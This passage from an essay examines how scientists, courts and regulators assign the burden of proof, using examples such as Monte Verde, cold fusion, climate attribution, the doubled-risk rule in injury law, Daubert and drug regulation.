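The two sides even disagree about where some samples came from, which a survey should be able to settle. *Monte Verde II* (Pino and Dillehay, 2023) dated the earliest sediment sealing the occupied layer to about 14,550 years ago, partly from two cores drilled near the site. Surovell's team says the cores came from the high terrace and so are irrelevant. Dillehay's team says they came from the low terrace and that Surovell put them in the wrong place on his map.

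### Who has to prove what at Monte Verde

For two decades, Dillehay was the newcomer who had to convince others. He now treats 14,500 years as the site's established age and puts the burden of proof on Surovell's team. In August 2026, when his team and Waters's published fuller versions of their criticisms in *PaleoAmerica*, he told Dunham that Surovell's team had not shown that the original interpretation of the site's geology was wrong. *Dillehay et al Rebuttal to Surovell et al. 2026 article in Science* (Dillehay 2026) contrasts more than a decade of work at the site with Surovell's few days along the creek, where his team did not excavate.

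Surovell thinks the original claim never met its burden. In Archaeology Podcast Network's *Monte Verde and the First Americans*, he says that claims that would change a whole field "especially should be subject to independent verification", but the 1997 group inspected the site without collecting a new set of dates. He also told Dunham that he had seen no criticism that undermined his main conclusions, which puts the burden on his critics to produce some.

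Dillehay and Surovell each regard their own view as the one that stands until somebody refutes it, and each has a reasonable basis for this. Dillehay has decades of published evidence that experts examined and mostly accepted, and Surovell is right that an important claim went a very long time without an outside test.

In this dispute, it is easier to say who should support each step than who must prove the whole case. Surovell's team says that water moved the wood and bones, so they should find a deposit that the bones could have come from. Dillehay's team has the seaweed, so they should let laboratories chosen by both sides identify and date it. Waters told Live Science that he would want anyone re-evaluating the site to do further work, including chemical tests on the bones and a search for ash too thin to see. Nobody can repeat the original excavation, because digging a site destroys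 it, as Surovell told Larson. If these tests don't settle the matter, the date may remain in dispute permanently.

Independent judges are also scarce. The Chilean newspaper Semanario Local (2026) describes the paper by Waters and his co-authors as completely independent of Dillehay's team, but one of them, Loren Davis, had signed both teams' letters in May. Waters and Davis have each excavated a site in the United States that they consider older than Clovis. In 2022 Surovell and colleagues argued that artefacts at both sites had drifted down into older layers. Surovell also has a stake. In The Debrief's *14,500-Year-Old Evidence of Human Presence in South America?*, Dillehay says that Surovell has spent his career defending the Clovis-first theory and calls his arguments "driven 100% by ideological bias". That may be a reason to check Surovell's samples, but it doesn't affect whether there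 is ash under the site.

Surovell's team says that its new date for Monte Verde supports a later arrival in South America. Strictly, the date, if correct, would only remove one piece of evidence for an early arrival. Concluding that people came late because nobody has proved that they came early requires assuming that early sites would have been found by now. Potter makes that assumption when he points to 50 years of searching and asks Gizmodo, "where are the other Monte Verdes?" How much their absence counts depends on how easy such sites are to find. Small groups leave few traces, wood and hide seldom survive, and the rising sea has covered much of the Ice Age coast.

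Other evidence that people arrived before Clovis does not depend on Monte Verde. Meltzer and colleagues report in *Genetic evidence and the peopling of the Americas* that two major branches of Native Americans separated about 15,700 years ago, probably south of the ice sheets. They add that animals such as bison and mammoth reached the middle of the ice-free corridor only about 12,600 years ago, which is late for the first Clovis hunters to have walked through it. Even if Surovell is right about Monte Verde, he would still have to account for this evidence before Clovis could become the default again.

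### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to run an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. The apparatus gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry, so they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

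Physicists wanted other laboratories to find the same heat, and they wanted evidence of the other products of fusion. When deuterium fuses in the ordinary way, one watt of heat comes with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill a person working beside the apparatus within hours. Fleischmann and Pons had reported only tens of thousands a second, and both were in good health. They suggested that an unknown nuclear process was responsible, but that claim also needed evidence.

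The equipment looked cheap, so laboratories around the world tried the experiment within weeks. A team at Georgia Tech announced that it had found neutrons, then withdrew the claim days later because its detector had been reacting to heat. Groups at Caltech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Britain's Harwell laboratory found no evidence of fusion. MIT physicists also showed that a peak in the Utah data, which Fleischmann and Pons had offered as a sign of neutrons, had the wrong shape. The state of Utah had already set aside $5 million for cold fusion when, in November, a panel advising the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive. The panel advised against a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments.

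The heavy burden of proof on proponents of cold fusion stopped the claim in about eight months, and it probably did not suppress a real discovery. In 2019 a group funded by Google reported that several years of new experiments had found no sign of the effect.

Scientists had recently accepted a true claim just as quickly under a similar burden of proof. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reported signs that a ceramic conducted electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any other known material. Many physicists doubted the result, but other laboratories had confirmed it by the end of the year, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 1987.

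| Claim | What sceptics demanded | Time taken | Has it held up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria cause ulcers | Trials in which removing the bacteria prevented relapse | 11 years to the US consensus | Yes |
| People lived at Monte Verde 14,500 years ago | Clear artefacts, undisturbed deposits and reliable dates | About 20 years to wide acceptance | In dispute again |
| People walked at White Sands 21,000 to 23,000 years ago | Dates on something other than water plants | Two years to the first new dates | So far, with some doubters |
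| Fusion can happen at room temperature | Replication and the expected neutrons | Eight months to official rejection | No |
| A ceramic superconducts at a record temperature | Replication | Less than a year to confirmation | Yes |

All five claims faced a serious burden of proof. The time needed to settle each one seems to have depended mostly on how quickly anyone could run the necessary test. Physicists could repeat an experiment in weeks, doctors had to wait a year to see whether an ulcer came back, and archaeologists had only one creek bank to study, most of which was gone. The table has no example of a false claim that was accepted under a light burden of proof, but such claims are common. About half of the social-science findings that Tyner and colleagues tested did not replicate, although each had met its field's standard for publication.

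### The claims nobody remembers

Marshall's rejected conference paper is famous because he was right and shared a Nobel Prize with Warren in 2005. The Australian Gastroenterology Society turned down seven other submissions for the same meeting, which historians of the ulcer dispute have no reason to mention. If all seven were worthless, the society's judgement looks much better than it does from Marshall's case alone.

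Histories of such disputes can make experts seem wrong more often than they were. Suppose that experts initially reject 200 startling claims, of which ten are true. Later writers tell the stories of all ten vindicated outsiders and of five notorious failures, such as cold fusion. Someone who reads those 15 stories will think that the experts were wrong two times in three, when they were wrong one time in 20. These numbers are invented, but real histories probably also overrepresent vindicated outsiders, since a wrong idea that experts ignored rarely makes an interesting story.

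In 2017, researchers reported in *Nature* that humans had been active near San Diego about 130,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years earlier than most archaeologists think people reached the Americas. Most commentators dismissed the claim out of hand, according to Laden (2017) in *About that 130,000 y.o. Human Occupation in California*. Laden thought that rejecting a claim this way was no better than making an unfounded one. The claim may be forgotten unless archaeologists find a second site of that age, in which case people will remember the episode as an example of closed-mindedness.

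There is also an opposite bias. Some rejected claims may have been true, but the people who proposed them gave up or died and nobody took up the idea again. Such mistakes would leave no trace, so experts wrongly rejected at least as many outsiders as were later vindicated, and nobody knows how many more.

Hindsight also distorts accounts of individual disputes. A historian writing in 2025 would probably have called Monte Verde a clear case of experts resisting a correct idea for too long. If Surovell turns out to be right, their twenty years of resistance will look too short. A fair judgement of the sceptics has to rest on what they knew in the 1980s, which is the same in either case.

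Researchers could get better evidence by choosing claims before anyone knows how they will turn out. For example, they could take all 67 submissions to the 1983 meeting, or every paper a journal received in a given year, and check decades later how many rejected claims were right and how many accepted ones were wrong.

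## Disputes over which hypothesis is the default

Biologists and climate scientists have also argued over which hypothesis should be the default, as archaeologists did at Monte Verde, but their disputes concern whole classes of claims instead of one site. The outcome affects what they study, because researchers seldom look for evidence of something they already assume.

### Adaptations and by-products

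In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained that biologists were too ready to presume that natural selection had shaped each trait for a purpose. When one story about a trait's purpose failed, biologists tried another, so no failure counted against the presumption itself. Gould and Lewontin argued that a trait could instead be a side effect of other features, and they compared such traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that are always left between round arches when a dome is built on them. Artists filled the ones at St Mark's with mosaics, which fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them. *Tyrannosaurus* may have had tiny front legs as a side effect of growing a huge head and hind legs, even if it then found a use for them.

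The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr answered in 1983 that biologists should still try adaptive explanations first, because nobody can prove that a trait arose by chance. That order is sensible, but it gives no reason to believe an adaptive explanation before testing it. It also sets no stopping point, since biologists can always think of another adaptive explanation.

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd made a similar complaint about evolutionary psychology in 1999. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had argued that natural selection gave people a specialised mental ability to detect cheats. Their main evidence was a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most people fail when the rule is about letters and numbers but succeed when it is about who has earned a benefit. Lloyd objected that the results show how people reason now, not how the ability evolved, and that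 Cosmides and Tooby had not ruled out the rival theory that people learn general rules about permission.

Lloyd later traced the problem to the question researchers start with. If they ask "What is this trait for?", they will treat "nothing" as a failure to answer. Asking which evolutionary factors explain the trait lets them accept either a purpose or a by-product as an answer.

### Birds on islands

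Ecologists had a similar dispute about competition. In 1975 Jared Diamond reported that some pairs of similar bird species near New Guinea never lived on the same island, and concluded that competition helped keep them apart. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that ecologists should first check whether chance would produce the same pattern.

Suppose, for example, that one species lives on 10 of 30 islands and another on five. If they settled independently, they would have about an 11% chance of never sharing an island. A group of 100 species contains 4,950 pairs, so even without competition, an ecologist could find hundreds of pairs that never share an island.

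Connor and Simberloff compared the real distribution of birds across islands with random distributions that had the same number of species on each island and the same number of islands for each species. Diamond and Michael Gilpin objected in 1982 that this built competition into the null hypothesis. If competition has confined a species to five islands, a model that fixes the number at five already includes some of the effect. They also thought that testing all the birds together hid the few groups that compete.

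So the "chance" hypothesis was less neutral than it sounded. Connor and Simberloff were right that a striking pattern needs to be compared with what chance would produce, and models like theirs became a standard tool in ecology. But these models did not settle the argument about Diamond's birds. He published the full records in 2001, and the two camps still disagreed after analysing them.

### A null hypothesis that hardly anyone believes

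Climate scientists have argued over which hypothesis should be the default when they study whether greenhouse gases affected a drought or a storm. Researchers have usually started from the null hypothesis that people had no influence, though almost all climate scientists think it is false. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, called global warming "unequivocal" and said that human activity was "very likely" the cause. Kevin Trenberth, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, concluded from this that researchers should reverse the null hypothesis and put the burden of proof on showing that there was no human influence.

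A journal editor invited Trenberth to defend this proposal and Judith Curry, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, to oppose it. Curry (2011) writes in *Null hypothesis discussion thread* that neither was to see the other's essay and that the same three experts would review both.

In *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability*, Trenberth (2011) argued that the old null hypothesis, that humans have not influenced the climate, leads to too many false negatives. If a region's temperatures rise by one standard deviation, only about 17% of new readings will differ significantly from the old climate, so a test on a single reading would miss the change about 83% of the time.

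Rare events are especially hard to test. RealClimate (2014), a blog by climate scientists, gives the example of a stranger in a pub whose die may roll sixes twice as often as a fair one. He rolls it 12 times to show that it is fair. At the 5% level, rejecting the hypothesis that the die is fair would take at least five sixes, but a die loaded this way produces that many only 37% of the time.

Reversing the null hypothesis does not solve this problem. Rainfall varies so much that researchers often cannot reject "no change". Trenberth admitted that the reverse is "trickier", because researchers would have to name a specific change, such as a 5% increase, and the same variability would stop them from disproving it. When the data are this noisy, researchers cannot reject the default, whichever hypothesis it is. A reader of Curry's blog predicted that people would say either that nobody had proved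 a significant human influence or that nobody had disproved one, depending on which side they were already on.

Trenberth's better argument comes from physics. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and he estimated that the air over the oceans already held about 4% more than in the 1970s. Storms therefore have more water to drop, which is a good reason to expect heavier rain before looking at a region's rain gauges. In Bayesian terms, this supports a higher prior, not a new null hypothesis. The blog post *null hypothesis in climate science* (2011) remarked that Trenberth seemed to be moving towards a Bayesian approach but had not quite reached it.

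Curry (2011), in *Nullifying the climate null hypothesis*, thought that a null hypothesis was of little use in studying human influence on the climate. The IPCC had said that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. On her blog, Curry wrote that disproving "no human influence" does not support that claim, because that hypothesis is trivially false. The matching null hypothesis would be "less than half", but the result would then depend on the difference between 49% and 51%, which she thought unimportant. She wanted scientists to debate the size of the human share instead. She also warned that reversing the null hypothesis might direct research money towards disproving dangerous climate change, which many sceptics would welcome.

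In a comment on both essays in the same journal, *In defense of the traditional null hypothesis*, Myles Allen (2011) called Trenberth's proposal misguided and Curry's worse. Human influence makes some weather events more likely and others less likely, and Allen wanted researchers to work out which. He argued that they should therefore assume it has not made a particular event more likely until the evidence suggests otherwise. Curry replied that Allen had misread her, because she had not proposed giving up hypothesis tests in general.

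Allen has the stronger argument about individual events. People have certainly changed the climate, but that does not mean they made a particular drought more likely, and they have made cold snaps less likely. His default is harder to defend where physics already predicts the direction of the change, as it does for heatwaves, because using it means ignoring evidence that researchers had before they started.

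### Two questions about one flood

As in biology, the choice of question matters as well as the choice of null hypothesis. The usual method of attribution, which Allen helped to develop, uses climate models to estimate how probable a kind of event is with and without human emissions. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *risk ratio*. A ratio of 2 means that emissions doubled the chance of such an event.

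Trenberth and others prefer to take the event as given and ask whether warming made it worse, which they call the *storyline* approach. Lloyd and Oreskes (2019), in *Climate Change Attribution*, compare the two approaches using a 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado. One team used the usual method and found that climate change had no effect on the chance of such a storm, or perhaps reduced it. Trenberth and his colleagues used the storyline approach and found that warming had supplied the storm with more water. Both could be right, because warming might make a type of storm rarer but wetter. A third team combined the approaches in 2017 and estimated that greenhouse gases had increased the heavy rainfall by 30%.

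Attribution specialists object that the storyline approach can mislead people by leaving out changes in winds and storm tracks, which may counteract the effect of warming. Lloyd and Oreskes reply that its supporters recommend it only when models simulate those changes too poorly to be useful. That is a fair defence of the method, but a reader who hears only that warming made a flood worse may wrongly conclude that it also made floods more common.

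### Eleven scientists and two standards

The standard of proof can change a conclusion even when the evidence and the experts stay the same. In *Tropical Cyclones and Climate Change Assessment. Part I* (Knutson, Camargo and colleagues, 2019), 11 scientists judged claims about cyclones in two ways.

The scientists used the strict standard to avoid false positives. They assumed that a change was natural and rejected that assumption only on strong evidence, such as a p-value below 0.05, preferably from several studies. They used the looser standard to avoid false negatives, asking whether the balance of evidence favoured a claim, meaning a chance of more than 50%, and relaxing the significance threshold for detecting a change to about 0.1.

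| Possible change | Human influence, strict standard | Detectable change, balance of evidence | Human contribution, balance of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest cyclones are more intense worldwide | Low confidence | 10 of 11 agree | 8 of 11 agree |
| More of the world's cyclones reach category 4 or 5 | Not detected | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Cyclones in the western North Pacific peak farther north | Low confidence (6 of 11) | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
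| Cyclones move more slowly worldwide | Low confidence (8 of 11) | 8 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Fewer hurricanes reach the US coast | Not detected | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The first row is consistent, because someone can have low confidence that people have made cyclones stronger and still think it more likely than not. One satellite record showed a slight increase in the intensity of the strongest storms, with a p-value of 0.1, which fails the strict test and is right at the limit of the looser one. Physical theory and computer models also predicted some increase.

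Even under the looser standard, a majority of the scientists saw a human contribution in only seven of the 17 claims they considered. None thought the balance of evidence showed a human contribution to the intensity of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012.

Eight of the 11 scientists agreed, but that 73% is a share of votes, not the probability that they are right. All eight might have put the probability at 55%. The individual answers in the supplement by Knutson and colleagues show that only Johnny Chan rejected a detectable increase in intensity. Chan thought better observations probably explained at least half of the increase, and no choice of threshold can remove that doubt about the data.

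This was also not a controlled experiment. The group changed the threshold and the form of the answer at the same time, asking for a level of confidence in one case and a yes or no in the other. The scientists also knew the purpose of each standard. But when experts disagree, it is usually unclear whether they differ about the evidence or about how much of it they need. Here the same people accepted a claim under one standard but not under the other, so the standard must explain much of the difference.

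Detecting a change under the strict standard can be slow. Knutson and colleagues cite an estimate that if the most severe Atlantic hurricanes became 10% more frequent each decade, scientists would need about 60 years to detect the change. By then such storms would be at least 60% more frequent. People who design sea walls cannot wait that long. But the group also warned that its claims under the looser standard had "substantial potential for being false alarms".

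Two of those claims soon gained support. In 2021 the IPCC judged it likely that the share of cyclones in categories 3 to 5 had risen over four decades, and very likely that cyclones in the western North Pacific were reaching peak intensity farther north. It had medium confidence that natural variation alone could not explain these changes. It still had low confidence in long-term trends in the overall frequency or intensity of cyclones, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in a 2025 critique of attribution research. Two successes are too few to show how often such early judgements prove right.

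### Reporting at the civil court's standard

If judges and planners often need only the balance of evidence, scientists could routinely report their findings by that standard. Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues recommend this to the IPCC in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (2021). They worry that people harmed by climate change could lose civil cases because scientists hold themselves to a higher standard than the courts do.

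The IPCC's guidance to its authors, written in 2010, attaches a probability to each of its terms:

| IPCC term | Probability | Enough for a civil claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Yes |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% | Yes |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Yes |
| Likely | 66–100% | Yes |
| More likely than not (optional) | Over 50% | Yes |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Unclear |
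| Unlikely | 0–33% | No |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | No |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% | No |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | No |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The guidance mentions the optional terms only in a note, for use when appropriate. Lloyd and her co-authors want one of these terms, "more likely than not", to be used routinely.

The table suggests that the problem arises only for claims with a probability between 50% and 66%. A claim that the IPCC calls "likely" already meets the civil standard. But a claim with a probability of 60% should also win in a civil court, and an IPCC author who uses only the main terms would call it "about as likely as not", which sounds like a tie.

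Ordinary readers may also underestimate the stronger terms. Lloyd and colleagues cite a survey in which people without a scientific background took "very likely" to mean 65% to 75%, not 90% or more. Printing the number beside the term might correct that mistake, but using "more likely than not" more often would not.

In part of their argument, they confuse significance with probability. They write that scientists "ordinarily demand a 95% standard" and compare this with the proof that courts require for a criminal conviction. The comparison is valid for the IPCC's terms, which are probabilities, but not for a significance test, which only limits how often chance would produce a false positive. Oreskes had made the same mistake in 2015. The mistake matters because a researcher who took "more likely than not" to mean a p-value below 0.5 would announce an effect in half of the cases where there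 was none.

The IPCC has encouraged this confusion. Its 2013 report explained that calling a human contribution to warming "very likely" to exceed half meant that scientists could reject the opposite at the 10% significance level. The IPCC then used judgement to allow for other uncertainties. The result looks like a probability, although it started as a significance test.

Another objection is that a lower standard produces more false positives. Lloyd and colleagues concede this but answer that every standard trades false positives against false negatives. If scientists report 100 claims that each have a 60% probability, about 40 of them will be false. Readers who understand the stated probability won't be misled, but a headline may omit it. A plaintiff may also need several such claims, for example that emissions strengthened a storm and that the extra strength caused the damage. This raises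 the conjunction problem, in which each claim is probable but all of them together may not be.

In its critique, the Cato Institute accepts that scientists may choose a different threshold if they do so openly, but it suspects that advocacy motivates the proposals. It quotes Trenberth's complaint that understating human influence harms public perceptions of climate change and debates about policy. Under Heather Douglas's rule about values in science, this concern might justify accepting a claim on less evidence, but it could not count as evidence that emissions strengthened a particular storm.

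It is also uncertain how many lawsuits the change would affect. Lloyd and colleagues say that civil cases may be lost because of the gap between the standards, but they do not identify one that was. They also report that the typical attribution study presented in court has a confidence level above 90%. In *Juliana v. United States*, one of the cases they discuss, young people sued the American government over its support for fossil fuels. The appeals court judges accepted that there was enough evidence of causation for a trial, but they dismissed the case in 2020 because they thought no court could order the remedy the plaintiffs wanted.

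The best part of Lloyd and colleagues' proposal is their closing suggestion to report what the evidence supports at several standards of proof. This is close to Richard Jeffrey's advice that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide when to act. A court needs a probability above 50%, but a town choosing the height of a sea wall might reasonably act on 20%, so a single new default would not suit both.

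### What climate scientists do now

The IPCC has not yet published a main assessment that could show whether it will take this advice. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* noted that the IPCC's uncertainty framework had not changed since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently. The reports of 2021 to 2023 kept "more likely than not" as an optional term. According to the IPCC, governments agreed on the outlines of the next three main reports in February 2025. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish them.

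Attribution researchers have not adopted Trenberth's reversal either. The Cato Institute found that attribution studies still start from the traditional null hypothesis, although some researchers now add expert judgement and other kinds of evidence to the statistics. One reason for adding them is that weather records are short or sparse in much of Africa and South America. A rule that requires strong statistical evidence will therefore miss more real effects there than in Europe, even if the effects are equally large.

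Many studies now appear within days or weeks of an event. In January 2025 World Weather Attribution, which specialises in such work, published a study of the Los Angeles wildfires before the fires were fully out. The group estimated that warming had made the hot, dry and windy conditions about 35% more likely, well short of the doubling that matters in some injury cases. Working this quickly risks error whichever hypothesis researchers start from. In 2018 a different team estimated the effect of climate change on Hurricane Florence while the storm was still active, but the team's peer-reviewed estimate months later was only about a tenth as large.

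Studies like these estimate the size of the human influence, as both Trenberth and Curry wanted, and a range of estimates makes the choice of null hypothesis less important. Knutson and colleagues report one team's estimate that warming made rainfall like Hurricane Harvey's, which flooded Houston in 2017, between 1.5 and five times as likely. That range excludes "no effect", so Allen's null hypothesis fails. But it includes increases smaller than a doubling, so someone who has to prove that warming at least doubled the risk would need more evidence.

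## What happens when the law moves the burden on a scientific question

The demand for a doubled risk comes from injury cases, in which judges have to use a study of thousands of people to decide a claim about one person.

### Why courts ask whether the risk doubled

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 workers get a certain liver disease, but that 15 in every 1,000 get it if they handle a solvent. The solvent has multiplied the risk by 1.5. Ten of the 15 would have fallen ill anyway, so the solvent is responsible for five of them, or one third. If 30 in every 1,000 get the disease, the solvent has multiplied the risk by 3 and is responsible for 20 of the 30, or two thirds. In general, if exposure multiplies the risk by R:

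share of exposed cases due to the exposure = (R − 1) ÷ R

The share is above one half only when R is above 2. If a court knows nothing else about a sick worker, the share is also the probability that the solvent caused that worker's illness, so the worker needs an R above 2 to win on the balance of probabilities. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific* lists American decisions that discuss or apply this rule, several of them about silicone breast implants.

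Everyone with the same exposure gets the same verdict under this rule. When R is 1.5, all 15 workers lose, though the solvent made five of them ill. When R is 3, all 30 win, though ten would have been ill anyway. A product with an R of 1.9 could make thousands of people ill without its manufacturer paying damages, because it would account for only 47% of the illnesses among those exposed.

The main objection is that the share describes a group, while the plaintiff is one person. Mengersen, Moynihan and Tweedie (2007), in *Causality and Association*, treat this as central to the difference between science and law. A worker who never drank and used the solvent every day for 30 years has a better case than the average worker in the study, and a heavy drinker who used it twice has a worse one.

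The formula can fail even if the plaintiff is typical, because it counts only extra cases. Courts also treat an exposure as the cause of an illness that the person would otherwise have got later. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a "common fallacy" to confuse extra cases with all the cases an exposure caused. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 workers would develop a disease at 60, and that the solvent makes the same ten develop it at 50. A study that follows everyone to 65 will find ten cases with the solvent and ten without it. R is then 1 and the formula gives zero, although the solvent harmed all ten workers.

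The formula therefore gives a minimum. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean case about smokers with lung cancer, concludes that an R above 2 is enough for a typical plaintiff if no evidence points the other way, but that an R below 2 is not decisive by itself. That seems right, so a court that dismisses every claim with an R below 2 is requiring more than the balance of probabilities. But a plaintiff with an R of 1.5 still needs other evidence, such as an unusually early illness.

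The survey of people exposed to the dry-cleaning solvent PCE found an odds ratio of 3.2. If that were a reliable estimate of R, the share would be 69%, and a typical plaintiff would win. But the confidence interval of 1.2 to 8.2 gives shares from 17% to 88%, and the calculation assumes that PCE caused the difference, which the survey could not establish.

Some courts and legislatures have relaxed the rule. Enid Costello worked in the office of an English factory that made steel drums, and died in 2006 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The trial judge found that asbestos at the factory had added 18% to the risk she already faced from the air in her town. That makes R 1.18 and the share about 15%. The UK Supreme Court still ruled for her daughter in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), because in mesothelioma cases English law requires claimants to prove only that the defendant materially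 increased the risk.

The US Congress took a different approach in 2000, when it created a fund for nuclear weapons workers. A worker with cancer qualifies if radiation at work was "at least as likely as not" the cause, so a probability of exactly 50% is enough. Officials also use the top of a 99% confidence interval for the probability instead of the best estimate. A worker can therefore qualify with a best estimate of 20% if the interval reaches 50%. Poor data about old radiation doses would normally hurt a claimant, but here it can help by widening the interval. South Korea has also calculated probabilities of causation in radiation compensation cases since 2005, according to *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018).

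### Which experts a jury may hear

A plaintiff usually needs an expert to explain such studies, and in American federal courts the judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert. The leading case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller had serious birth defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, none of which found that Bendectin caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of the human data.

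The lower courts rejected this testimony under a 1923 rule that scientific evidence must rest on generally accepted methods. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced that rule. Under the Federal Rules, a judge must decide whether the testimony is relevant and reliable, and may consider whether the theory has been tested and peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers and whether other scientists accept it. Although the families won this argument, they lost their case in 1995, when the appeals court applied the doubled-risk rule and pointed out that none of their epidemiologists claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk.

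Rule 702, which governs expert testimony in federal courts, requires that the testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023 it has also stated that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. This burden already existed in principle, but the committee that drafted the amendment explained that many judges had been leaving jurors to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly.

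Experts on both sides have to meet Rule 702, but the rule matters more to the plaintiff. A plaintiff without an expert on causation usually has no case, and the judge ends it before trial, while a manufacturer whose expert is excluded can still argue that the plaintiff has proved nothing. So in practice, a rule about admitting evidence makes the plaintiff's burden of production heavier. Schachtman Law describes a 2012 case about a stroke drug that helps only about 30% of the patients who get it in time, and no one can tell which ones. The appeals court held that the evidence met neither Rule 702 nor the civil standard of proof.

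Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of the RAND Corporation examined 399 federal court opinions from 1980 to 1999. After *Daubert*, judges at first rejected a larger share of challenged expert evidence, but the share later fell. Judges may have become more lenient, or lawyers may have stopped offering experts who were likely to be rejected. The opinions don't show which explanation is right, because cases that lawyers turned down never produced opinions.

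### Proof of harm and proof of safety

Regulators must also decide what happens to a product while the evidence is incomplete. American law puts the burden of proof on the company for new drugs but on the government for dietary supplements. Since 1938, companies have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug is safe, but under the original law they could start selling it if the agency did not object in time. Amendments in 1962 also required companies to prove that a drug works, using well-controlled studies, and to wait for the FDA's approval. Under a 1994 law, companies can sell most supplements without approval, and the FDA must prove that a supplement is unsafe before it can remove it from the market.

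Ephedra, an herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight, shows the effect that difference can have. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra supplements in 1997 but did not ban them until 2004, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. A company that wanted to sell the same stimulant as a new drug would have had to pay for the studies and complete them before selling it.

For decades American law treated industrial chemicals more like supplements. The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989 after ten years of work, but an appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later. The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous but held that the EPA had not shown a ban was the least burdensome way to control the risk. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, which made the agency's later rule on PCE easier to defend.

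The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 with the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply data on its hazards. Larger amounts require more data. Companies must also apply for permission to keep using the most worrying chemicals. To get it, they must show that they control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Trichloroethylene, one of the solvents that contaminated the water at Camp Lejeune, has needed such permission since 2016.

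REACH moved only part of the burden. If European authorities want to restrict a chemical that is not on the permission list, they must still show that it presents an unacceptable risk. Registration also proves little unless somebody reads the data. The EU's chemicals agency originally had to check only 5% of the registration files, and lawmakers raised the share to 20% in 2020.

### The precautionary principle

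People who want sellers to prove safety often appeal to the *precautionary principle*, but some versions of it don't specify who has the burden of proof. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of "full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A regulator could follow this and still have to prove that damage is likely. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, does put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

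The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because inaction has risks too. Banning an insecticide may protect wildlife but allow malaria to spread, so the principle forbids both the insecticide and the ban. A rule that requires proof of safety only for new products also protects old ones, however dangerous they are. Replacing an old product quickly can also introduce new risks. Some dry cleaners replaced PCE with the solvent 1-bromopropane, which the EPA has since found also presents an unreasonable risk.

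The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it would stop. If the ban threatens harm as serious as the insecticide does, and the evidence for both threats is about equally good, the principle does not recommend the ban. This avoids the paralysis, but regulators then have to compare the harms on both sides, much as they would when setting a prudential burden of proof by the harm each error would cause. The principle adds most when the possible harm is irreversible and nobody can give its probability, because the formula for weighing those errors needs a probability.

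### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Economists have tried to measure the harm from inaction using the 1962 drug amendments. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman reported that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the growth of the drug market to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law. The prediction stayed close to the old level, so he attributed almost all of the decline to the law.

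Peltzman considered whether the missing drugs might have been useless. He reasoned that if many of the drugs introduced before 1962 had not worked, doctors would have noticed and stopped prescribing them, and their sales would have fallen faster than those of drugs that met the new standard. He found little sign of this. He concluded that patients had lost far more by going without good drugs than they had saved by avoiding bad ones, and compared the net loss to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

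Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins objected in 1975 to Peltzman's use of sales to measure a drug's benefit, since doctors can keep prescribing a drug that does not work. The FDA's review of older drugs supports their objection. The agency applied the new standard to drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman could still be right if those products had small sales. But some had been on the market for more than 20 years, which suggests that doctors can go that long without noticing that a drug does not work.

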